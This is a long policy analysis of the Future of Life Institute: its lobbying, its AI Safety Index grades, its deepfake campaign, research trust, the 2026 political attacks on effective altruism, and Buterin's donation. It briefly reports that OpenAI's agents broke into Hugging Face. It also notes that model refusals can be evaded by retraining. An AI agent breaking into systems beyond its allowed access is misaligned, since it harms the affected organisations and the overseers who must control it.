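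The 23 technology companies and trade groups with the largest lobbying budgets in Brussels declare spending a combined €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives €151 million because it covers the whole digital industry, not only organisations that spend at least €1 million. The industry employs the equivalent of about 890 full-time lobbyists there, more than one for each member of the European Parliament, while The Future Society declared the equivalent of two.

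Not all of this money goes into opposing safety rules. Anthropic lobbies on AI safety standards and supported SB 53, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerates when he says that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The companies also lobby on copyright, electricity prices, exports to China and 6G networks, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the lobbying totals leave out the more than $180 million that AI companies and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

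A larger budget doesn't guarantee a win either. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared spending doesn't show that any official changed a decision. In 2026 the trade group that Schruers leads asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Opponents of regulation did better in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's AI law in court. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled. Lobbying totals don't include the cost of such lawsuits.

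## Does doing all three make each work better?

Doing all three kinds of work probably helps each a little, but nobody has shown that one organisation has to do them all. FLI's best examples of combining them are an index that grades AI companies and a campaign against deepfakes, and both relied heavily on other groups.

A single organisation might gain in four ways:

- Its research gives lobbyists evidence, and trains people who can advise officials.
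- Its outreach makes politicians more willing to act on the advice.
- Its lobbyists find out what officials don't know, and can tell the people who fund research.
- It can move money quickly from one job to another.

Suppose a senator's aide asks an FLI lobbyist whether outsiders can test an AI model without learning the company's secrets. The lobbyist doesn't know, so a colleague funds a study. FLI then publicises the study, and the lobbyist takes it to the aide. A group that only lobbies could ask a funder for the same study, but this might take longer, and the funder might say no.

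### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index, which FLI started in 2024, is an expert assessment that also gets press coverage and gives FLI's policy staff something to show legislators.

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public sources such as the companies' safety reports, test results and news stories. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects that companies seldom discuss openly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

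The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's written plans for handling dangerous models), existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

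The graders include Stuart Russell; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but another grader, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which has received an FLI grant.

No company got more than a C+. The table compares the 2026 results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The highest possible score in 2026 was 4.3.

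| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The companies did worst on existential safety, where the top grade was a D+. The experts thought none of the leading companies had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was building. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

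Axios covered these broken promises in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), pointing out that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This is close to FLI's case for binding rules. But FLI couldn't control what every article emphasized, and Krishan (2026) led *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* with the panel's criticism of Anthropic's military work.

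Companies can also earn credit for agreeing or cooperating with FLI, by endorsing its 2025 statement on superintelligence, answering its questionnaire and supporting safety regulation. If the graders weighted every indicator in an area equally, these three would make up only 5% of the overall score. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the questionnaire, but it still got a D for information sharing. The grades therefore don't depend much on agreeing with FLI, though a company that dislikes its score could easily complain that they do.

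### Has anyone acted on the grades?

Six of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded in both years improved their scores. This could mean that companies care about the grades, but FLI also changed the indicators and added a new expert between the two editions, and the companies had new laws to obey. FLI notes that five of them published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Four companies weakened their promises to pause, which matters more to FLI than a small rise in the average score.

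The questionnaire has had a more definite effect, because it gets some companies to disclose information. OpenAI, for example, told FLI that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to an outside body. A legislator drafting a reporting rule could use that answer, though California's SB 53 already requires companies to report the most serious incidents to the state.

It is harder to tell whether the Index has influenced any laws. In its 2024 annual report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the first edition a critical step towards accountability, but names no law or company decision that resulted from it. Regulation's influence on the Index is easier to see. FLI gave its graders summaries of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and the EU's code of practice so they could compare companies' behaviour with what governments already expected.

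FLI could use its next editions to test whether its grades affect companies. In 2026 it began grading how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they control military uses of their models. If companies improve faster on these two subjects than on similar ones that FLI doesn't grade, the grades are probably contributing to the improvement.

### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) combined the three jobs more directly in its campaign against deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people, made with AI). According to its *Protecting Against Deepfakes*, the campaign began in February 2024 with partners including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Encode and ControlAI. FLI and its partners wanted to make everyone in the "supply chain" legally responsible, from the companies whose models can produce deepfakes to the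 people who spread them.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) analysed the deepfake bills in Congress and recommended amendments. FLI also recruited well-known artists for the public side of the campaign. Its August 2024 press release, *Ara and Annie Lennox speak out on deepfakes*, cites a poll in which 75% of Americans wanted to hold AI developers liable when people use their image models to cause harm.

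FLI claims that the campaign later played "an instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, but gives no evidence for this in its annual report. The claim seems to rest on the overlap between the two coalitions. SAG-AFTRA asked Newsom to sign the bill, and many of its members signed an open letter supporting it. FLI had already worked with the union on deepfakes and may well have asked for its help with the bill.

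But the union had its own reasons to worry about AI, which had been a central issue in its 2023 strike. Encode helped sponsor SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in the same month the deepfake campaign began, so the campaign is very unlikely to have recruited Encode. A good test would be to ask the union's staff who first approached them about the bill, and whether they would have supported it anyway.

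Newsom's behaviour shows the limits of this kind of alliance, because he could give the actors what they most wanted without accepting the wider safety rules. In September 2024 he signed two laws protecting actors from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. The same day, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Fortune*, he warned that SB 1047 might have a "chilling effect" on developers who share their models openly. The Future of Life Institute (2024) bought a full-page advertisement asking him to sign the bill, but he vetoed it 12 days after that warning.

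FLI also says the campaign helped in the Senate's debates on whether to override state AI laws. This claim is a little more plausible, given Senator Blackburn's concern for musicians, but Tennessee's music industry could easily have raised that concern with her without FLI.

Much of the work against deepfakes came from separate groups. PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* lists the Center for AI Safety among those who helped prepare or promote a February letter. FLI and ControlAI promoted the same letter by email, according to VKTR's reprint of the announcement. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* shares its main demand and some statistics with FLI's campaign page. Encode and another policy group, ARI, ran their own joint campaign and petition for two deepfake bills in Congress.

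One of those bills, the Take It Down Act, became law in 2025. It punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and makes websites remove them. It doesn't make the developers of AI models liable, so FLI and its partners did not get their main demand.

### A precedent from the end of the Cold War

A better-documented case of research helping to produce a law comes from nuclear policy. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and it was unclear who would control its nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large private foundation, had funded research on preventing nuclear war for years. With its support, a Harvard team that included the physicist Ashton Carter wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (1991), a study of what might happen to the weapons if the country broke up.

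Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who had visited Moscow soon after a failed coup that August, was already worried. In the autumn he and a colleague in the House proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but they withdrew the plan in mid-November because too few members supported it. The United States was barely out of a recession, and foreign aid was unpopular.

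On 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, and three experts, including Carter and the former defence official William Perry, met Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Two days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller plan, which provided $500 million, mainly to secure and destroy weapons. The resulting law, known as Nunn-Lugar, paid to remove thousands of nuclear warheads from service.

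The timing is good evidence that the research helped, since a similar idea had failed only two weeks earlier. But the new plan was also cheaper, and it was easier to defend because it was about weapons instead of general aid. Carter and Perry's book *Preventive Defense* (1999) gives the fullest account of the meetings, and they had reason to remember their own part as important. The research probably gave Nunn better arguments and helped win over other senators, but he already believed Soviet weapons were dangerous.

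Two of the people Carnegie funded, Perry and Carter, also joined the Defense Department in 1993 and helped to run the programme. Each later became defence secretary. FLI can reasonably hope that some of the people it funds will take similar government roles in AI policy.

The Nunn-Lugar case is much weaker evidence that one organisation should do all three jobs. As a private foundation, Carnegie could inform senators but not lobby them. Universities and think tanks did the research, two senators wrote the bill, and there was no large public campaign. AI campaigners also have a harder task, because senators in 1991 already knew that nuclear weapons could kill millions of people.

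### Politicians, research questions and speed

Public support doesn't reliably make politicians act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for voters' anger in the 2026 elections, yet thinks federal policy is badly out of line with what voters want. President Trump could veto a strong bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. A campaign that made a few senators fear losing their seats might matter more than one that raised national support by a few points. In either case, politicians respond to what voters think, regardless of which organisation persuaded them.

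MIRI is a better example of advocacy leading to research, since its governance team now studies how countries could verify the halt it campaigns for, a question diplomats would certainly ask. But a funder can also learn what legislators ask without employing a lobbyist, by reading ControlAI's published accounts of its meetings.

FLI can move money fast, as its growth in 2025 showed, but so can Coefficient, which leaves most of the work to others. Speed seems to depend more on having plenty of money and few people to consult than on doing all three jobs.

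Some money and people can't move easily between research, outreach and lobbying. The legal cap on lobbying stops FLI from moving a large research budget into lobbying, and a mathematician can't quickly become a good lobbyist. Even MIRI, a single organisation with reserves, took years to change its main activity.

### Could separate specialists do just as well?

The rival explanation is that these benefits come from having good researchers, campaigners and lobbyists who talk to one another, whoever employs them. A common funder could pay for all of them and introduce them, much as Hamburg did in 1991. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fits this explanation quite well. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and safety tests from the Center for AI Safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helped it assess how companies treat staff who report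 problems.

A single organisation should have its biggest advantage when information is urgent or confidential. Anyone can quote a published report, but a lobbyist might know that negotiators will settle a clause next Tuesday, or that one senator is undecided. She can tell a colleague at once but might hesitate to tell another group. FLI could support its case with dated records showing when lobbyists' questions led to new research, and when research reached officials in time to change a decision. If a funder with separate grantees kept the same records, an outsider could compare how long these steps took under each arrangement.

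SaferAI is also a useful comparison because it publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks. A researcher could count how often legislators and journalists cite SaferAI's ratings and FLI's. FLI's would probably be cited more often, but FLI is better known and has more money, so the researcher would also need to compare citations per dollar.

A large funder could run a fairer test by paying for 20 policy studies and randomly choosing ten for an organisation with its own lobbyists to present to officials. Independent advocacy groups would present the other ten on the same budget. If officials used the first ten more often, that would be some evidence for FLI's model, though with only 20 studies the difference would have to be large to rule out luck.

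## Does lobbying damage trust in the research an organisation funds?

Lobbying probably damages trust a little, but looking partisan damages it much more. In experiments, a scientist who argued for climate policies mostly kept the public's trust, while a journal that endorsed a presidential candidate lost a lot of trust among the other candidate's supporters. Researchers don't seem to have run a similar test on a charity that both funds research and lobbies. In 2026 allies of President Trump attacked AI safety groups, including some that mainly do research, because of who funds them.

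### Three ways to lose trust

Suppose FLI gives a computer scientist a grant to study whether countries could detect a secret attempt to build superintelligence. FLI wants a ban on building superintelligence, and a ban is hard to defend if countries can't check that others are obeying it.

Bias can enter before a researcher starts work, because FLI chooses the question. It might pay for ten studies on how to enforce a ban and none on how a ban would harm people waiting for new medicines. Even if each study were honest, together they would give a one-sided picture. FLI's 2024 competition on AI and poverty is a mild example, since FLI picked the subject but left the winners free to conclude that AI will help poor countries.

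Bias can also enter when a researcher writes up her results. If she finds that countries couldn't detect cheating, she may soften her conclusion in the hope of another grant. Outsiders can rarely catch this because they don't see what she deleted. Some of Coefficient's grantees openly support opposite policies, so disagreement doesn't automatically end a grant there. But those are established organisations, and a doctoral student living on an FLI fellowship has more to lose.

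Even if a researcher does excellent work and concludes that detection is possible, a senator may ignore her finding because FLI paid for it. Nobody has done anything wrong in this case, and better research methods won't help if the senator judges the work only by who funded it.

### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson. They showed his biography and one of his Facebook posts to American adults, 1,235 of them according to IFLScience. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, as Eos explains, from a plain description of new evidence to a call for a specific policy. Kotcher and colleagues published the results in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

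One of the team reports in The Conversation that people found Wilson just as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal power stations, as when he described the evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. The team suspects that scientists risk more credibility when they advocate unpopular policies, though one example can't establish that. Conservatives trusted Wilson less than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

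Participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment can't show how people react to party politics. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the results but warned scientists not to take them as permission to say whatever they liked.

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied a far more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. The next summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the other half a text about the journal's new visual design. He then compared the two groups, including only the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

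The table uses standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to show the effect of reading about the endorsement. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05, not significant |
| Requests for a *Nature* article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05, not significant |
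| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05, not significant |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02, not significant |

The requests for articles show a change in behaviour. Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't seen the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement also had little apparent benefit, since it didn't noticeably change people's views of either candidate. Zhang questioned people only once, so he couldn't tell whether the loss of trust lasted.

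More recent experiments by Alabrese, Capozza and Garg suggest that scientists lose credibility when they take either political side. The researchers showed invented profiles of academics to 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists. People found politically neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly an academic took a side, the less people trusted the research or wanted to read it, especially people who supported the other side.

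In German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times*, 81% of people in April 2020 thought political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science. People were more divided about whether scientists should get involved in politics.

### Do the results apply to a funder?

FLI probably has less trust to lose than *Nature* did. Zhang found that the journal's endorsement damaged trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who had been sure it would happen. Most people who have heard of FLI know that it campaigns, so another open letter won't surprise them.

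The law also bars FLI, as a 501(c)(3), from the most damaging kind of politics, endorsing candidates. Zhang uses Donner's scale, which ranks supporting a policy as a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. FLI's lobbying for safety tests looks more like Wilson's post about coal than like *Nature*'s endorsement, though that could change if its causes became associated with one party.

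But Wilson and *Nature* were speaking for themselves, while the computer scientist with an FLI grant may never have lobbied anyone. The closest evidence about funders comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its maker had funded the trial as when the government had, and they marked down company-funded trials whether the trials were good or bad.

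People sometimes discount sound work because of the funder. Unlike a drug company, the Future of Life Institute doesn't make money from a favourable result, so its grants would probably arouse less suspicion. A direct test would give legislators' aides the same AI safety study and vary only the line about who funded it and what else the funder does.

### The case against the funding network

Critics of AI safety funding usually worry more about the network of donors and grantees than about any one study. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarises the complaint that a group with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Some critics feared this would distract Congress from present harms, and others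 feared the fellows would go easy on the big AI companies.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, aims to supply government with people who understand technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Congress needs such people, and scientific societies have paid for fellows there since the 1970s. The objection is that a donor with strong views about AI was paying people who would advise on it. The ultimate donors can also be hard to identify. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

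At least some people in the movement wanted this kind of influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a 2017 speech by Jason Matheny, who later became head of the research organisation RAND. He encouraged effective altruists to work in government and argued that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and that RAND did not approach AI mainly as an existential threat. Encouraging people who share your concerns to enter public service isn't sinister, but it makes their advice harder to present as neutral.

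Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on academic research by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine how its ideas spread through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A donor who funds several of these can shape which questions seem important without telling anyone what to conclude. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, and their account can't show that its conclusions are wrong, since a close-knit group may still be right about a danger.

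### The attacks of 2026

The criticism became much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, says right-wing commentators then began to ask whether donors had organised the warnings. They soon traced money to people and groups linked with effective altruism.

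The Trump administration took up the theme within days. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that a White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families".

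Some effective altruists do care about the suffering of farmed shrimp, but this has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. When a donor supports many causes, opponents can use any of them to discredit the people it funds. Seven months earlier, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* had attacked Coefficient over old grants for criminal justice reform. Coefficient's spokesperson replied that the grants were meant to improve public safety, cut government spending and keep families together, and that Coefficient had stopped making them in 2021.

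The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the most specific allegation, that a letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies was part of a premeditated effort. They signed it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it asked the government to slow automated AI development. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. As evidence, the article cites people's former jobs, political donations and accounts on an effective altruism forum.

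Those links show that many of the people involved moved in the same circles, but not that anyone planned the campaign before the break-in or that the 1,300 employees didn't mean what they signed. The Stanford Review also wrongly describes Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, as its current leader.

Glasspool Malone and Malone make a stronger argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. Donors pay the researchers who define a danger, the groups that test AI models, the fellows who advise the government and the journalists who explain it all to the public. All these people may be sincere, but if they mostly cite one another, an outsider can mistake one community's view for agreement among independent scientists.

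This is a good reason to count two groups with the same donor as less than two independent sources. But funding doesn't explain all the worry about AI. FLI's 2015 letter attracted eminent signers before Musk had promised any grants. The main facts of the Hugging Face break-in also don't depend on who funds Redwood, one of the groups that investigated it, because OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

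Glasspool Malone and Malone also criticise METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. They claim that METR announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026 without naming the source of most of the money, and point out that METR relies on AI companies for free access to their models. If they're right about the money, METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of donors and amounts.

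The effective altruism movement's own replies have mostly been about its values. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpret them, and that it could explain them better. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, replies to the Trump administration in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He cites an estimate by GiveWell that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that other critics of the administration consider the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

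These are fair answers to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people. They don't address the more careful criticism, because donors can save many lives from malaria and still fund a lopsided set of AI studies.

### When OpenAI demanded documents

Links between funders and grantees can also expose nonprofits to legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including FLI, Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was backing its critics.

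OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's funding. Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants, FLI had later given money to Encode, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. But FLI now relies on a gift from Vitalik Buterin, and Encode denied that Musk was involved with it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, objected that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about California's SB 53. That request is much harder to explain as an attempt to find out whether Musk was funding Encode.

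Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to object to a subpoena or spend time searching years of emails. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said its subpoena left the group unable to get insurance. FLI can handle these burdens far more easily than its smaller grantees can.

OpenAI sent its subpoenas mainly to its public critics, and the subpoenas contained no accusations of bad research. But a scientist might reasonably hesitate to take money from a campaigning funder if doing so could mean handing over private emails to a company's lawyers. Scientists who also want to work with that company are the most likely to be put off, and safety researchers often need access to its models.

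### The Ploughshares Fund and the Iran deal

The Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco charity that works on nuclear dangers, ran into similar trouble after it funded experts, campaigners and journalists working on the same subject. In 2015 it supported an agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. The Associated Press later reported some of the fund's grants from that year.

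| Recipient | What it is | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| J Street | Liberal Jewish group that campaigned for the deal | $576,500 |
| Arms Control Association | Research and advocacy group | $282,500 |
| Brookings Institution | Think tank | $225,000 |
| Atlantic Council | Think tank | $182,500 |
| National Public Radio (NPR) | News broadcaster | $100,000 |

Ploughshares got the result it wanted that September, when the deal's opponents in the Senate fell short of the 60 votes they needed. Ploughshares' problems began in May 2016, when Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, told the *New York Times Magazine* that "we created an echo chamber" of experts in favour of the deal. He named Ploughshares among the outside groups that had helped. The Associated Press published its story about the grants two weeks later.

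The payments alone don't show that Ploughshares changed anyone's opinion. Many of the experts had supported arms control for years, and NPR said its funders had no influence over its reporting. But opponents could now dismiss the analysts, campaigners and journalists together. The loss of trust came too late to affect the vote, and it probably had little to do with Trump's withdrawal from the deal in 2018, since he had always objected to its terms.

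In 2024, FLI funded a similar mixture of work. It paid the Federation of American Scientists for policy research, Encode for campaigning and Tarbell for journalism. FLI announced those grants itself, but its website lists only part of the money for 2025.

### What would protect the research?

Outside peer review is good at catching weak methods and overstated conclusions. FLI used expert reviewers to choose its projects in 2015, but a funder also needs outsiders to check the finished work, and they can be hard to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities. They escaped academia's bad habits but may also have lost some of its strengths. Reviewers from that world may share an author's assumptions, so a study of how to enforce a ban should also go to an arms inspector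 or an economist who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon.

Peer reviewers see only the studies that someone has paid for, so they can't correct a funder's biased choice of research questions. Published grant criteria are more helpful for this. FLI's 2015 call for proposals stated roughly what share of the money each subject would get, so outsiders could object before FLI picked any winners. Criteria are less useful when they are so broad that almost any project would qualify, or when the funder approaches grantees privately.

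Putting lobbying in a separate body makes it easier to show that research money didn't pay for it. It probably does less for public trust, especially if the two bodies share a name, as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund do. Coefficient leaves nearly all lobbying to groups it doesn't run, but critics still attack it. Many object to its donors' views and connections. For example, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, notes Coefficient's close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

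Separating the choice of studies from the people who run the campaigns would help more. FLI could give an outside panel a fixed budget for several years and let it choose the questions and the researchers. The panel would need some members who oppose a ban on superintelligence. Researchers would need a written right to publish whatever they found, and FLI would have to give up the power to cancel a grant because it disliked the results. This would address FLI's influence over the questions and researchers' fear of disagreeing with it, though a hostile senator might still dismiss a study because FLI funded it.

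Five per cent of FLI's 2025 grants would have given such a panel about $1.3 million, enough to fund quite a few policy studies. FLI would have to accept that some of the studies would help its opponents.

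## Who decides how the money is divided, and who can object?

FLI's five directors, the same five people who founded it in 2014, have the final say over its money, and hardly anyone outside can overrule them as long as they obey the law. Even Vitalik Buterin, whose gift pays for nearly everything FLI does, could only complain when he came to dislike its methods.

### The Shiba Inu gift

According to Buterin's account in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of their coins in 2021 without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned them. The coins were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected a crash and hurried to get rid of them, but first he had to phone his stepmother in Canada and ask her to read out a 78-digit number that he kept in a closet.

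He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining coins between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis. The CryptoRelief gift, which included some other joke currencies, was worth an estimated $1.2 billion (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*).

These paper values were unreliable because few people were trading Shiba Inu, so selling a huge number of coins would push the price down. InfluenceWatch puts FLI's share at $665.8 million. In a statement quoted by AMBCrypto, Buterin recalled thinking that the price would fall a hundredfold within days and that FLI would get $10 million to $25 million at most. By his account, it got about $500 million. This is broadly consistent with FLI's tax return. Intellispect, which compiles such returns, lists total revenue of $549.5 million for 2021,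 which probably reflects FLI's losses on the coins as it sold them.

The rush helps explain why Buterin attached no conditions. Negotiating how FLI would use the money could have taken weeks, and he thought he had days. He also believed he was making a much smaller gift. The public was slow to learn its true size. In January 2023, VICE World News still gave the amount as $25 million, the size of the grant programme FLI had announced in 2021.

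### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X about FLI. He wrote that people kept linking him to FLI's policies and that he wanted to correct the record. He had already raised his concerns with FLI privately several times.

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes much of the post. Buterin recalled that in 2021 FLI showed him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He complained that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. He feared that large, well-funded political campaigns could provoke a backlash or "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile".

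His main example was protection against engineered diseases:

1. FLI wants AI models and the machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests.
2. People can get round such refusals, for instance by retraining a model.
3. Campaigners who rely on refusals may therefore try to ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change.
4. They may then back one trusted company and try to stop everyone else from catching up.
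5. The rest of the world would treat that company and its supporters as enemies.

The first two steps of Buterin's argument are stronger than the next two. A safeguard that an expert can evade may still stop an amateur, but Buterin is right that nobody should depend on it alone. FLI, however, wants to stop every company from building superintelligence and has not asked governments to favour one. Its Pro-Human Declaration opposes monopolies, and Buterin praised both the declaration and FLI's research on how to avoid concentrating power.

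He also argued that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger, and he mentioned leaks from government laboratories. This point is harder for FLI to answer, because a ban on superintelligence that exempted military laboratories would have the same weakness.

Whether FLI changed course depends on what Buterin saw in 2021. FLI already employed a policy director that year and was lobbying on the EU's AI Act, so political work wasn't new to it. But its public campaigning has since grown a great deal. Its marketing costs rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025, even before its 2026 advertisements, though grants were still its largest expense.

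CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports the reasons Buterin said FLI gave him, which were that AGI was advancing fast and that FLI had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk, the news site that published Malwa's report. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, and Max Tegmark had already made a related case in the 2024 annual report for overseeing the companies.

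The companies spend far more on lobbying than FLI does, which is a good argument for more political work in general. But it doesn't resolve Buterin's worry that well-funded campaigns can produce bad laws.

Buterin prefers technology that helps people defend themselves, and he recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems. FLI also funds some similar work, including through a 2024 contract with Mithril Security. He and FLI therefore disagree more about how much to rely on governments than about which projects are useful. Secure hardware could protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence.

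### What a gift without conditions does

Vitalik Buterin, who donated to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), accepts that giving money doesn't entitle a donor to a say in policy, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. FLI states on its finances page that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and it credits his gift with guaranteeing its independence.

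That independence lets FLI demand a ban on superintelligence without worrying that a donor who owns technology shares will stop giving. Coefficient Giving has less freedom. Its staff had to look for other donors when Good Ventures didn't want to fund some conservative advocacy.

A donor who can stop paying can make an organisation reconsider a bad plan. Buterin lost that power when he handed over the coins. FLI now gets its money from the Lightcone Foundation, which is unlikely to act as an independent check because Aguirre sits on both boards. Buterin kept more influence over the half of his gift that went to India, because CryptoRelief used part of it to support Balvi, his own research initiative.

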